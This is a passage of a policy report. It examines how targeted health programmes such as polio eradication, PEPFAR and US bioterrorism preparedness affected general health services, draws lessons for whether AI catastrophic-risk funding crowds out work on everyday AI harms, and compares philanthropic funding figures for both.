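Polio programmes also lent their staff and equipment to work on other diseases. Nsubuga and colleagues surveyed 127 public health workers in 43 African countries in 2017. About three-quarters rated polio's contribution of skilled staff, data management and surveillance networks highly, and about six in ten said the same of laboratories and field vehicles. The benefit seemed greatest for work that resembled polio vaccination. Among those who answered for immunisation programmes, 78% said their programme had benefited greatly, compared with 28% of the 25 who answered for programmes on diseases such as diabetes and cancer. But the polio programme had at some time paid 45% of the respondents, so the survey did not fully avoid the bias of earlier assessments.

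Nigeria's response to Ebola is stronger evidence because it involved an actual emergency. In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought the virus to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Nigeria already had an emergency operations centre for polio, where officials and outside agencies worked together from the same data. The health ministry used this structure for Ebola and put the polio centre's deputy manager in charge. Health workers traced people who had been near a patient and checked them daily for symptoms. WHO declared the outbreak over in October, after 20 cases and eight deaths.

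Nsubuga and colleagues write that Nigeria relied heavily on its polio resources in its Ebola response. Nobody can know how many people would have caught Ebola without them, but the work suited polio staff well because they already knew how to find people at home and report quickly. The same resources had done much less for ordinary care. According to van den Ent and colleagues, only 46% of Nigerian children received three doses of DPT in 2013, the year before the outbreak. A targeted programme can evidently prepare a country for another emergency without fixing its routine services.

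### Which designs worked better?

The programmes with the best results added workers or planned for other care. Ethiopia and Malawi enlarged their workforces, whereas NGOs in Mozambique hired many doctors from the public sector. In Lesotho, HIV programmes brought retired nurses back as mentors instead of taking nurses from clinics. The government then struggled to take over the mentors' pay because international NGOs had paid more than it did, so matching public wages from the start might have worked better. In Uganda, joint plans and shared transport helped other services benefit from HIV money, and in Bihar managers arranged cover before each campaign.

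Written commitments to help general services were less dependable. Van den Ent and colleagues scored each country's annual vaccination plan on five criteria, including whether it specified what polio staff would contribute. Angola met all five in 2014 and 2015, yet its vaccination coverage fell from 77% to 64% between 2013 and 2015. Job descriptions also had limited effect. *Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel* covers 467 polio-funded staff in the same ten countries, who spent 46% of their time on polio and 22% on routine vaccination. In Afghanistan, 96% of these staff had routine vaccination in their job description, but they spent only 15.8% of their time on it and a quarter had formal training in it.

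Polio was still spreading in Afghanistan, and pressure to meet the main target probably explains much of the gap. *Why using polio infrastructure to support broader health services* (Closser, 2015) notes that routine vaccination was one of the four official parts of the eradication strategy from early on. Some places neglected it because people believed they had little time to eradicate polio and that improving routine vaccination would take too long. India's polio programme gradually gave more help to routine vaccination after the country's last case in 2011, when its staff had more time. Polio workers were therefore most able to help other services when their main job was nearly done, which is also when donors have the least reason to keep paying them.

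## What happens to general services when targeted funding ends?

Some of the help a targeted programme gives to general services costs little to keep. A nurse who has learned to investigate outbreaks can still do it after the programme closes. Other help needs money every month, such as fuel for the motorbike that carries blood samples to a laboratory. When the programme's budget runs out, that help stops unless a government or another donor starts paying.

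In *The effects of polio eradication efforts on health systems*, a global polio official divides the polio campaign's assets into those that can disappear, those that general services should take over, and those that the world will still need for monitoring outbreaks. The officials in the study disagreed about which assets belonged in which group, and about whether to preserve the staff or only their work.

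### Why a cut is not an increase in reverse

Governments seem to spend somewhat less of their own money on health when aid rises, but they may not spend as much more when aid falls. Murray and colleagues, who defended the displacement estimates, wrote in 2013 that nobody knew whether the two effects were the same size. To restore funding for clinics, a finance ministry that moved money from clinics to schools ten years ago would have to take it back from the schools.

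Staff may not return to the public service either. A doctor who left a public clinic for a charity and then loses that job can emigrate or open a private practice. The public service may also have stopped doing some work itself because the programme did it better. If a donor abruptly stops paying laboratory technicians, the service may need years to train replacements.

A programme can help general services while it lasts and still leave them worse off when it ends. Suppose, for example, that a programme gives them help worth $5 million a year, while the government cuts its own spending on them by $3 million. They are $2 million better off than they would have been without the programme. When it ends, help worth $1 million survives and the government restores $1 million of its cut. The remaining cut of $2 million exceeds the surviving help, so general services are now $1 million worse off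 than if the programme had never existed. They have lost $3 million since the programme's last year, but that fall overstates the programme's benefit, which was $2 million.

Cuts to targeted funding can also benefit general services. Akinyemi, Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *A qualitative exploration of the contributions of Polio Eradication Initiative*, report that more than half of skilled health workers leave their posts for each polio campaign. With fewer campaigns, they would spend some of that time on ordinary patients.

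### Who would pay for what polio built?

For many years the Global Polio Eradication Initiative spent more than $1 billion a year, mostly where health systems were weakest. Its staff looked for children with sudden paralysis, ran laboratories, managed vaccine supplies and persuaded hesitant parents, and in many places they did similar work for other diseases. By the mid-2010s its officials worried about losing these staff and the work they did. They remembered that the smallpox programme had closed without a plan for keeping its staff and their local knowledge.

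*Transition Planning For After Polio Eradication* sets out the original idea. Each country would lead a six-step process, which the polio initiative would help organise. Governments would eventually run the work through their health ministries and pay for it themselves.

Closser, Neel and colleagues (2024), in *From legacy to integration in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, describe how this plan failed. They interviewed 11 officials who had worked on it at the global level, and drew on 105 interviews with polio staff in four countries. Many officials in UN agencies thought the international community had a moral duty to keep paying. Donors feared an indefinite commitment, so the planners replaced the word "legacy" with "transition". Health ministries had often had little to do with the polio system and did not always see how it would be useful to them.

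In 2017 a separate team at WHO took over the task from the polio initiative, and the group that had been helping countries plan later closed. Several officials blamed donors' fear of long-term bills. One remembered the message as "Stop pushing this, because it's threatening our resource mobilisation." These are recollections of old disputes, but people from opposing sides gave Closser's team much the same account.

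Some governments could easily have replaced polio funding themselves, but for others it would have been impossible. *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems' resilience* (Tediosi, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared polio funding with each government's health spending from its own revenue. The funding equalled 0.1% of that spending in India, 7.5% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and more than a third in South Sudan and Afghanistan. These figures use polio budgets from 2018 to 2022, after large cuts had begun, so some countries had previously depended on the money even more. Neither WHO nor the polio initiative had a formal exit strategy, whereas Gavi and the Global Fund withdraw from countries in defined phases.

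### What happened when the polio money fell?

India has come closest to a successful handover. Its government spent more than $1 billion on polio eradication in the 2000s, and its officials worked with WHO's surveillance staff from the beginning, so they knew how useful the network was for other outbreaks. According to *IDSP Key Activities & Achievements*, a page from India's National Centre for Disease Control, the government had taken over surveillance of polio, measles and four other diseases in 417 districts by March 2026. It plans to take over the remaining 388 by March 2027, sixteen years after India's last polio case.

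Even India may lose some of the people who made the network effective. The government cannot guarantee them jobs, and they usually earn more than its salary scales allow, according to the Transition Independent Monitoring Board's *The lost art of future-proofing* (2025). The polio initiative created this board in 2016 to monitor the handover.

Ethiopia's government had used polio money to improve its supply chain and employ surveillance officers, much as supporters of the diagonal approach recommend, so it had more to lose. Between 2017 and 2020, polio funding there fell by 70% and staff numbers by 43%, while PEPFAR's funding fell by about half. Officials told Closser and colleagues that the work passed to government offices whose staff had less experience and lower pay.

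The cuts were even deeper in Nigeria (81%) and the Congo (more than 80%). The Congo has since had repeated outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio. These occur when the weakened virus in the oral vaccine spreads among unprotected children and regains the ability to paralyse. Lost funding may have contributed, but a 2016 change in the vaccine also left children in many countries less protected.

In 2019, one Nigerian official predicted that a badly handled withdrawal would bring down the country's entire health system. Tediosi and colleagues collected indicators from 20 countries, which show no general collapse up to 2021. The number of WHO staff paid with polio money fell by 31% between 2016 and 2021, yet surveillance for paralysis stayed roughly stable from 2018 to 2021. Measles vaccination stagnated or declined, mainly during the pandemic. Countries rated their own laboratories and emergency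 services as improving. But three of the five researchers worked for WHO's transition programme, and national averages can hide failures in some districts.

Much of the system survived because WHO began paying for it in lower-risk countries. *Vaccine-Preventable Disease Control in the WHO African Region* reports that 46 of the region's 47 countries were testing sewage for polio by 2025. National governments took over much less of the cost. The Transition Independent Monitoring Board reports that three-quarters of the priority countries relied on the polio initiative for more than 60% of their polio functions. In Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean, only a handful of governments were paying for more than 40% of core polio work themselves.

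The board also says that polio accounts for more than 10% of total health spending in two-thirds of these countries. That looks too high, since in Tediosi's study polio exceeded 10% of even government health spending, which is a smaller total, in only two of the 16 countries with data. The lists of countries differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

Moving the cost from one outside funder to another left the system exposed when both ran short of money. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) reports the polio initiative's budget cut for 2026 and a further gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029. The United States, which had supplied about 15% of WHO's budget, was leaving the organisation. Levin's *World Polio Day* (October 2026) reports that Britain was ending its direct funding of the initiative.

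African health ministers adopted a ten-year plan in August 2026 that calls for sustainable domestic financing, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Health ministers adopt framework to safeguard Africa's polio gains* (2026). Earlier plans called for similar things. WHO now monitors countries for at least three years after they leave its priority list, in case they regress, according to its *Polio Transition Progress* (2026).

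### Does integration protect services from a cut?

A system that merges targeted programmes into general services still needs money, though reformers often recommend merging so that the work will last. Nearly every African country adopted a general system for reporting disease outbreaks around 2000, in which the same health workers use the same registers for every disease. USAID, the American aid agency, paid for much of the system in its first decade, when it performed well. The Transition Independent Monitoring Board writes that performance fell markedly when that money ended. Some disease programmes then built separate systems because they could not rely on the general one.

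In Afghanistan and Pakistan, by contrast, polio surveillance is largely separate from surveillance for measles, hepatitis and influenza. The polio programme has given those other systems little support, and the board expects them to continue unaffected if polio money stops.

Personal relationships can last without any formal arrangement. Adepoju (2026), in *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built*, describes a community organiser in northern Nigeria, Rabi'u Baswua, whose team asked a local Islamic leader to persuade a family that opposed polio vaccination. More than a year after the project ended, people in the settlement still phone Baswua about health problems and ask when the vaccinators will return. Their trust helps protect children only if vaccinators are still available.

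### The American freeze of 2025

The polio cuts took years, whereas stop-work orders halted PEPFAR's programmes within days of President Trump's order on 20 January 2025 to pause foreign development aid for 90 days. *Effects of Stop-Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention* describes what followed. A court order allowed programmes funded through the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to resume on 11 February. Most of those funded through USAID received termination notices, and a few continued under a waiver for HIV testing and treatment. Health ministries and charities dismissed staff even from programmes that could legally continue, because they did not know whether the money would come. The US government later abolished USAID.

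The funding losses soon affected laboratories and supply chains. PEPFAR had paid for four-fifths of Zambia's system for carrying samples to laboratories, according to *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia*. The system collapsed when the organisations that paid for fuel, couriers and laboratory staff withdrew. Local clinics ran out of supplies and could not get samples processed. The freeze also disrupted data systems and halted orders for test materials that were about to arrive.

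Zambia's government told its own health workers to take on more HIV care, but this did not make up for the staff who had gone. The order probably left those workers less time for other patients. If so, general services lost staff time to HIV care because the HIV programme had shrunk, which is an unusual form of crowding out.

Other countries had similar problems. *Impact of PEPFAR Funding Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes* (Luke and Konah, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and reports from sub-Saharan Africa and found disruption in all six parts of a health system as WHO defines them, including staff, information, medical supplies and financing. South Africa alone lost more than 8,000 PEPFAR-supported health workers. This is good evidence that health systems lost resources, but it does not show how many people with other illnesses went untreated, and few researchers have measured that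 directly.

The cuts also hit other targeted programmes. The global measles programme had relied for years almost entirely on the CDC's money and expertise. The American withdrawal left the programme's laboratory network, which also helps track other viruses, $22 million a year short. The Transition Independent Monitoring Board reported in October 2025 that temporary funding might last until the middle of 2026, with no clear plan after that.

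Some of the most serious reported losses of ordinary care came from cuts to general and humanitarian aid. In Yemen, 54 health facilities closed after American support ended in March 2025. *A global health crisis in the making* cites an estimate by the charity Save the Children that about 200,000 people in Congo had lost access to health care. These losses are weak evidence of whether HIV programmes had been supporting other services, because much of this money was never for HIV.

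The death tolls that newspapers often quote come from models, not from counts of individual deaths. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* cites estimates of more than 120,000 deaths from the disruption of PEPFAR by November 2025, including more than 13,000 children. Another projection put AIDS-related deaths at 4.2 to 6.3 million by 2029 if PEPFAR's programmes ended. These estimates depend on assumptions about how many people went without treatment and for how long. They mainly concern HIV, so they don't measure harm to general care.

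### What does a failure after a cut show?

The collapse of Zambia's courier system shows that laboratories needed the service and that Zambia had come to depend on PEPFAR to provide it. It is much less clear what would have happened without PEPFAR. The government might have built a smaller courier network of its own, which would still be running, or it might have built nothing.

The United States froze its funding suddenly, so the damage in 2025 was probably greater than a planned withdrawal of the same amount would have caused. With three years' warning, a government could have hired some of the couriers and finished paying for the test materials.

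A service that keeps running after a funding cut is also ambiguous evidence. The programme may have supported it until the government took over, as in India, or hardly supported it, as with measles surveillance in Pakistan. Judging a targeted programme fairly means counting its benefits while it ran as well as the state of services afterwards, because ten years of better laboratory care may be worth having even if the laboratory then closes.

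Researchers could learn more by tracking vaccinations, births and malaria treatment for several years after 2025 in clinics that relied heavily on PEPFAR and in similar clinics that relied on it little. If care in the dependent clinics fell below that in the others and stayed there, that would be strong evidence of lasting harm from dependence.

### Have governments replaced the money?

Where there is evidence, governments have only partly replaced what they lost. Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the 2025 health budget to offset lost American aid, though approved money is not always spent. Zambia mainly redirected existing staff. Some governments may be able to do more over time. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* reports that governments' own health spending grew almost twice as fast in PEPFAR countries as elsewhere between 2010 and 2023. But many of the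 poorest countries face war or heavy debt, and their budget rules can make it hard to move money from a polio programme into routine vaccination.

The United States has since changed how it gives health aid. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would sign multi-year agreements directly with governments and rely less on charities. It would keep paying for drugs, tests and frontline health workers at first, and governments would gradually take over these costs. Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. The United States promised up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Several other African governments signed similar agreements that month.

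These agreements could help general services, because a nurse on the health ministry's payroll can treat malaria as well as HIV. They could also repeat the polio programme's difficulties if governments cannot match the salaries that charities paid. The agreements send aid through governments, and researchers have found displacement in aid sent this way. Kenya's promise to spend more is a safeguard, similar to the spending targets that Lu and colleagues recommended in 2010, but it will protect ordinary clinics only if the extra money does more than replace US funding for HIV staff and drugs.

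## Which lessons from health should carry over to AI?

The effect of HIV programmes on other health services depended heavily on local conditions, such as the supply of trained staff. Only some of those conditions hold in AI. Some of the differences make programmes against AI catastrophe more likely to weaken protection against everyday harms, and others make them more likely to strengthen it.

### How HIV programmes and AI programmes differ

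Rich countries paid for most HIV programmes in poor ones, and the clearest evidence of displacement concerns aid that passed through the recipient government's accounts. Philanthropists, AI companies and governments fund catastrophic-risk work in AI, and little of that money reaches the budget of a consumer or privacy regulator. Displacement is therefore less likely than in health, because a finance ministry has little incoming grant money to offset by cutting the regulator's funding. Displacement becomes more likely where one government pays for both kinds of work, because it may pay the staff of a new testing institute by holding down an older agency's budget.

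Poor countries had public clinics before PEPFAR, though many clinics lacked staff. AI has no equivalent, only regulators, courts and other bodies that exist mainly for other purposes. A targeted programme therefore has less to take away, but any loss is harder to notice, because the most likely damage is that a government never sets up an office it otherwise would have. Good spillovers are also less likely. PEPFAR's laboratories could help other patients because clinics could send in samples, but a new test for AI models does little for a regulator that has nobody to run it.

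Skilled staff are scarce in both fields, but the jobs probably overlap less in AI. An HIV clinic and a maternity ward both need nurses. A team that checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs machine-learning engineers and virologists, while a consumer agency mostly needs lawyers and investigators. Programmes against catastrophe are therefore less likely to draw most staff away from work on everyday harms. The risk is greater for the few people who could do either job, such as engineers who can examine a model and officials who understand the technology well enough to write rules for it.

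HIV drugs reduced demand on general services, but a programme against a disaster that has never happened cannot do this, so it is more likely to leave those services worse off on balance. However, its staff may have time to spare while there is no disaster to respond to.

Success is also harder to measure. PEPFAR could count patients on treatment, and the polio programme could count paralysed children. But when the US Congress asked for statistics on bioterrorism preparedness, Richard Besser, the official in charge, replied, "how do you measure (improvement), how do you quantify that", according to Claims Journal's *D.C. Struggles to Ensure Public Spending is Helping U.S. Prepare for Bioterrorism* (2007). Managers who can't measure success may adopt whatever number they can count, such as people vaccinated or models tested, and keep it up at the expense of other work. Because nobody can show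 that such a programme has done enough, there is no clear point at which to stop raising its budget while people are frightened, and the budget is hard to defend once the fear passes. The programme is therefore more likely to crowd out other work, at least in the early years.

HIV and polio programmes have no real equivalent of the AI companies, which build the systems that might cause a catastrophe, pay for much of the testing and employ many of the people who do it. Their money adds to the total, so work on everyday harms need not lose any. But a company has an interest in which harms get attention. Rules about a future disaster may cost it less today than liability for bad advice or biased decisions, although strict testing rules could be expensive too. If companies acted on that interest, work on catastrophe would be more likely to draw attention and lawmaking away from everyday harms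 than to draw away money.

### What bioterrorism money did to American health departments

American spending against bioterrorism is a closer guide than HIV to what happens when a government prepares for a disaster that may never come. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Federal preparedness grants to the states rose from $40.7 million in 1999, their first year, to $950 million in 2002. Much of the money went to state and local health departments, which also vaccinate children, investigate outbreaks and treat people without insurance.

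Supporters of bioterrorism preparedness programmes expected a "dual benefit", in which the same laboratories and staff would deal with both anthrax and ordinary infections. But Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004) wrote in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* that the programmes had contributed to death, illness and "waste of public health resources without evidence of benefit".

For *Progress and Peril* (2003), Elin Gursky interviewed 42 senior health officials across ten states. The law barred states from using bioterrorism grants to replace their own spending, and 29 of the officials immediately said this had not happened. Yet 12 officials, from seven of the ten states, either admitted it or described something very similar. In the clearest case, a state withdrew all its funding for services that local departments were legally required to provide, gave them the same amount in bioterrorism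 money, and told them to do the bioterrorism work as well as provide those services.

The states were also in a severe budget crisis, and many of the cuts would surely have happened without the grants, so it is hard to say how much the grants were to blame. CBS News covered a report that 32 states had cut their own public health spending. The worst cuts were in Massachusetts and Michigan, at almost a quarter. A Massachusetts official denied that the arrival of federal money had made preparedness a special target for cuts.

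In some places the grants saved jobs. Several health departments moved employees who faced redundancy into the new bioterrorism posts, and one official kept posts open until those employees could apply. But people who had worked on tobacco or teenage pregnancy were now preparing for anthrax, often without the right training. A count of staff would miss the loss of the everyday service.

Other researchers found modest effects. Staiti, Katz and Hoadley (2003), in *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?*, reported from visits to 12 communities that public health had gained visibility, stronger infrastructure and better links with other services, but that preparedness work had also diverted some staff and caused some delays. In *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States*, by Markowitz and Rosner (2004), state officials described better laboratories and disease tracking,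 but also fears that bioterrorism would distort their priorities.

The best statistical evidence comes from Avery and Wright's 2010 paper, *Does Federal Assistance to Health Departments for Bioterrorism Preparedness Improve Local Public Health Activity?*, which used a 2005 survey of 850 local health departments. After allowing for leadership, local conditions and other resources, Avery and Wright found that departments with more federal preparedness money did more epidemiology, the work of tracking and investigating disease, but not significantly more or less of other public health services. They took this as a reason to doubt that the money had strengthened public health broadly. It is also a reason to doubt that the money did broad damage. But a survey from a single year can't show how each department had changed, and departments that were already good at epidemiology may have attracted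 more money.

The gains were also at risk once funding fell. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports that the main federal preparedness grant fell by 40% from its 2006 peak, and that health departments had to cut staff and preparedness work. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes the extra laboratory spending after 2001 as a brief surge.

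### The smallpox campaign of 2003

The most serious complaints concerned the smallpox vaccine. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, which no longer occurs naturally, in case terrorists had obtained the virus. The plan aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteers in 30 days, and then up to 10 million more people in a second stage. The government said it had no information that an attack was imminent.

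The campaign initially came with no money of its own. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, says the CDC told states to pay for it out of the bioterrorism grants they already had. By March 2003 the states had committed all but 7% of those grants to other preparedness work. The CDC put the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 a person, but two associations of health officials estimated the full cost, including planning and follow-up, at $204 and $265 a person. At those prices, 500,000 vaccinations would have cost between $102 million and $133 million. Seven per cent of the $918 million the CDC had made available in 2002 is about $64 million.

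Local health departments made up the difference with resources from other work. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003) describes a survey by their national association. Of the 539 departments that answered the question, 79% said smallpox vaccination had harmed their other bioterrorism preparations, such as plans for an anthrax or "dirty bomb" attack. About half said preparedness work had taken resources from ordinary services, while a third said it had helped those services, mainly through better relationships with local partners. The association was lobbying for more federal money at the time, and the survey recorded opinions without counting, for example, how many children missed a vaccination. But the officials who spoke anonymously to Gursky gave similar accounts. One said, "It took everything we had for months—and no one was vaccinated." Some had put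 off outbreak investigations and planning for pandemic influenza.

The campaign had vaccinated 39,579 people by July 2004, 8% of its initial target, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). Hospitals and volunteers had worried about side effects and about who would compensate people who fell ill, and reports of heart problems in March 2003 frightened away many of the remaining volunteers. The government made another $100 million available that May, when only a few hundred people a week were coming forward.

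Some of the smallpox work proved useful almost immediately. In May and June 2003 monkeypox, a related virus, spread from imported rodents to pet prairie dogs and then to people, with 71 reported cases in six states. The smallpox vaccine also protects against monkeypox, and the affected states had both the vaccine and people trained to give it. The Institute of Medicine notes that the evidence for these benefits is mostly anecdotal. Reports of the first cases also took 13 days to reach the CDC, a delay that could have been disastrous with smallpox.

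The best-documented harm from the smallpox campaign was to preparation for other disasters. Something similar could happen in AI if a government ordered its testing institute to concentrate on one frightening scenario, with a fixed deadline and no extra staff.

### Do health security and universal coverage compete?

Global health has a broader version of this dispute. *Normative convergence between global health security and universal health coverage* defines global health security as the activities needed to limit the impact of acute health events that cross borders. Universal health coverage means everyone can get good care without financial hardship. The first leads governments to pay for surveillance and emergency response, and the second for clinics, staff and insurance.

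According to the review *Global Health Governance and the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, critics argue that the health security agenda takes resources from primary care, especially in poor countries. Others reply that countries that pursue only universal health coverage are slow to react in an emergency. The review concludes that COVID-19 exposed the limits of relying on either approach.

Officials often call the two goals two sides of the same coin. *Global health security and universal health coverage: from a marriage of convenience to a strategic, effective partnership* warns that this slogan can distort priorities because it hides differences in what each goal requires. The paper recommends strengthening health systems as the most promising way to serve both, which is close to the diagonal approach.

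Countries that do well on health security tend to do well on universal health coverage. Assefa, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Global health security and universal health coverage*, found a correlation of 0.662 between national scores on an index of each, which means that scores on one index account for about 44% of the variation in the other. This does not settle whether the two goals compete for money. Rich countries can afford both good clinics and good surveillance, so the scores would be correlated even if every extra dollar for surveillance came out of a clinic's budget.

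### One capacity for many emergencies

Emergency planners have tried to reduce this competition with what they call all-hazards planning. They begin with the tasks that most emergencies share, such as finding out what has happened, deciding who is in charge, warning the public and moving supplies. They then add whatever a particular threat requires. *Medical preparedness for bioterrorism and chemical warfare* recommends the approach because it stops planners from concentrating on weapons of mass destruction and neglecting other threats. The main federal preparedness grant now covers infectious diseases, natural disasters, and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological events, according to *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management Increase the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Emergency Planning and Response?*

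All-hazards planning also uses preparedness staff's spare time. An official in a southern state told Gursky that bioterrorism alone did not provide enough work to keep staff busy, but that work on related needs could fill the gap. Accounting rules sometimes prevented this. The CDC divided its 2002 grants among six areas of work, and one official complained that the paperwork made it hard to use money across them. Eleven of the 42 officials said the CDC's guidance was inflexible and often encouraged narrow, separate programmes.

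The approach can serve many kinds of emergency without serving ordinary patients, a limit that its name can obscure. For example, a system that can alert every hospital at any hour helps in a flood or an outbreak, but does nothing for a woman who needs antenatal care.

An AI equivalent might be a single office that receives reports of all kinds of AI failures. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes a database modelled on aviation's confidential reports of near misses, along with shared tools for monitoring AI systems after release. Kasirzadeh also argues that visible short-term benefits could help sustain investment in reducing existential risk. Staff who handled reports of fraud and dangerous medical advice every week would stay in practice for more serious failures. But the office would do little for everyday harms if companies had to report only failures that could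 kill many people.

### Is biology a poor guide to AI?

Many people who work on catastrophic risk doubt that much can be learned about AI from biology. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the policy researcher Akash Wasil finds useful models in pandemic preparedness, such as regular drills and an office that advises the president directly. But he also lists three differences between the two fields. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI models. Dangerous biological research takes place in regulated facilities, while private technology companies develop the most powerful AI. And every pandemic threat involves a biological agent, whereas AI could do harm through terrorists, hostile governments or systems that escape control.

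These are good reasons not to copy a smallpox plan for a rogue AI system, but they matter less here because this report compares institutions. A budget office that wants to save money, or a manager who has lost three engineers, faces much the same problem whatever the new programme is meant to prevent. The health findings about money, hiring and deadlines should therefore carry over best.

It is less certain that findings about shared tools carry over to AI. A laboratory can test for anthrax and influenza with some of the same equipment because both are microbes. AI dangers vary more, so a tool built for one may be useless for another. However, many AI harms come from the same few models, and an inspector with access to a model could test whether it helps with weapons and whether it gives harmful advice to teenagers. Wasil's point about private companies applies to the institutions as well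 as the danger, because a government that relies on companies for access and expertise has less control over which harms they examine.

### What to expect in AI

If the health findings carry over, spending on everyday AI harms should suffer mainly where one funder pays for work on both those harms and catastrophe from a budget that is not growing. Several American states appear to have replaced their own health spending with bioterrorism grants during a budget crisis. New money from AI companies or philanthropists should do little harm to regulators' budgets, just as health aid to charities did not seem to reduce government spending. It would count against this second prediction if regulators lost funds in the places where such private money had grown fastest.

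Work on everyday AI harms should lose few staff to catastrophe programmes overall, but the losses should be serious among people who are hard to replace. In health, Mozambique's public sector lost experienced managers to charities, while Ethiopia trained thousands of village health workers within a few years. In AI, a few engineers and senior officials would leave work on everyday harms, and the number of lawyers and investigators would change little. The losses should ease as universities and employers train more specialists. If they kept growing despite this training, a shortage of specialists would be a poor explanation for them.

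Alarm about catastrophe will probably raise public interest in AI harms generally, at least for a time, as alarm about anthrax did for public health. Officials' time is more at risk than public interest, because head nurses in Mali and local health departments in 2003 had to drop routine tasks to meet a campaign's demands. If experiments found that reading about AI catastrophe made people care less about fraud or discrimination, that would contradict the prediction about public interest.

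Tools built to prevent catastrophe should help with everyday harms that require similar work, and hardly at all with others. Bioterrorism funding was associated with more epidemiology but not with more of other services, and polio staff helped vaccination programmes far more than programmes for diabetes or cancer. So tests of what a chatbot will tell a user may help protect people from dangerous advice, but should reveal little about whether a bank's software discriminates against them. To use these tests, regulators would also need access to them and staff with the right skills.

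Health offers the least evidence about law, since researchers have measured budgets and services much more often than bills. Markowitz and Rosner report that after 2001, a draft model law on emergency powers set off a broad discussion of what health authorities should do. A law about catastrophe can therefore prompt discussion of more general questions. Over several years, legislatures should be able to pass laws on both kinds of AI harm. The smallpox campaign suggests that the greater danger comes after a law passes, when an existing agency receives a new duty and a deadline but no new money. Researchers could test this by counting the cases of everyday harm that such an agency takes up before and after the new law.

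## Has catastrophic-risk work drawn money and researchers away from everyday AI harms?

If AI follows the pattern of global health, work on catastrophe should take little money from work on everyday harms, because the two mostly have different donors. It should also take few people, though some of them would be hard to replace. Funders have now published enough for a rough test of the prediction about money, but there is much less evidence about people.

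### How much money does each side have?

The largest funder of catastrophic-risk work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

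Those sums exclude its grants against pandemics and biological weapons, which had passed $150 million partway through 2026. The sums also count money promised, which recipients may spend over several years. For example, a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three years.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is new to the field and has made "AI resilience" one of its first three priorities. The programme covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so it includes some everyday harms.

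Foundations also fund work on everyday AI harms. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, formed a coalition called Humanity AI in autumn 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the coalition will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Security here includes automated decisions about credit and lending. The total combines a shared fund with members' own grants, some of which they might have made anyway.

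| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | about $350 million | AI safety grants it directs, mostly for wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | none | about $250 million | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people |
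| Humanity AI | from autumn | about $100 million | One-fifth of the five-year total |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million | $50 million | Grants to community charities |

Philanthropic funding for AI safety, including money from smaller funders, probably came to a little over $500 million in 2025 and could reach $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough. The 2026 figure for Longview is its figure for the first half of the year doubled, and money that one funder passes to another may be counted twice. The totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

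Coefficient Giving alone is therefore committing about ten times as much a year as Humanity AI plans to spend. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend). The grant is twenty times the $8 million that Humanity AI's shared fund gave its first 12 recipients.

Much of the money in the last two rows of the table does not pay for protection against harm. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grants to 163 local charities that are exploring how AI could help their work. Humanity AI's shared fund opened a $10 million call for proposals in September 2026, limited to education, work and culture (Humanity AI, 2026). A group that investigates discriminatory lending software would have to fit its project into one of those areas.

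But charitable giving is a poor measure of total spending on protection against everyday harms. Regulators, courts and police provide much of that protection, and taxpayers fund them.

### Has any funder moved money from one side to the other?

Nobody seems to have identified a major funder that cut its grants on everyday AI harms to pay for work on catastrophe. The earliest evidence comes from 2023, when warnings about extinction first received wide news coverage. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were then important funders of three small organisations: the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software; AI for the People; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In three cases, a foundation gave the same organisation multi-year grants in both 2021 and 2023, and the 2023 grant was worth more per year each time.

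| Recipient and funder | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, from Ford | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| DAIR, from Ford | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| AI for the People, from MacArthur | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

Together, the two foundations awarded the three organisations about $3.1 million in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, a few months after the alarm began. Foundations can take that long to approve a grant, so the 2023 total might not yet reflect a change in their priorities. Three organisations are also a small sample. MacArthur's two-year grant to DAIR was running out in 2023, with no sign of a replacement.

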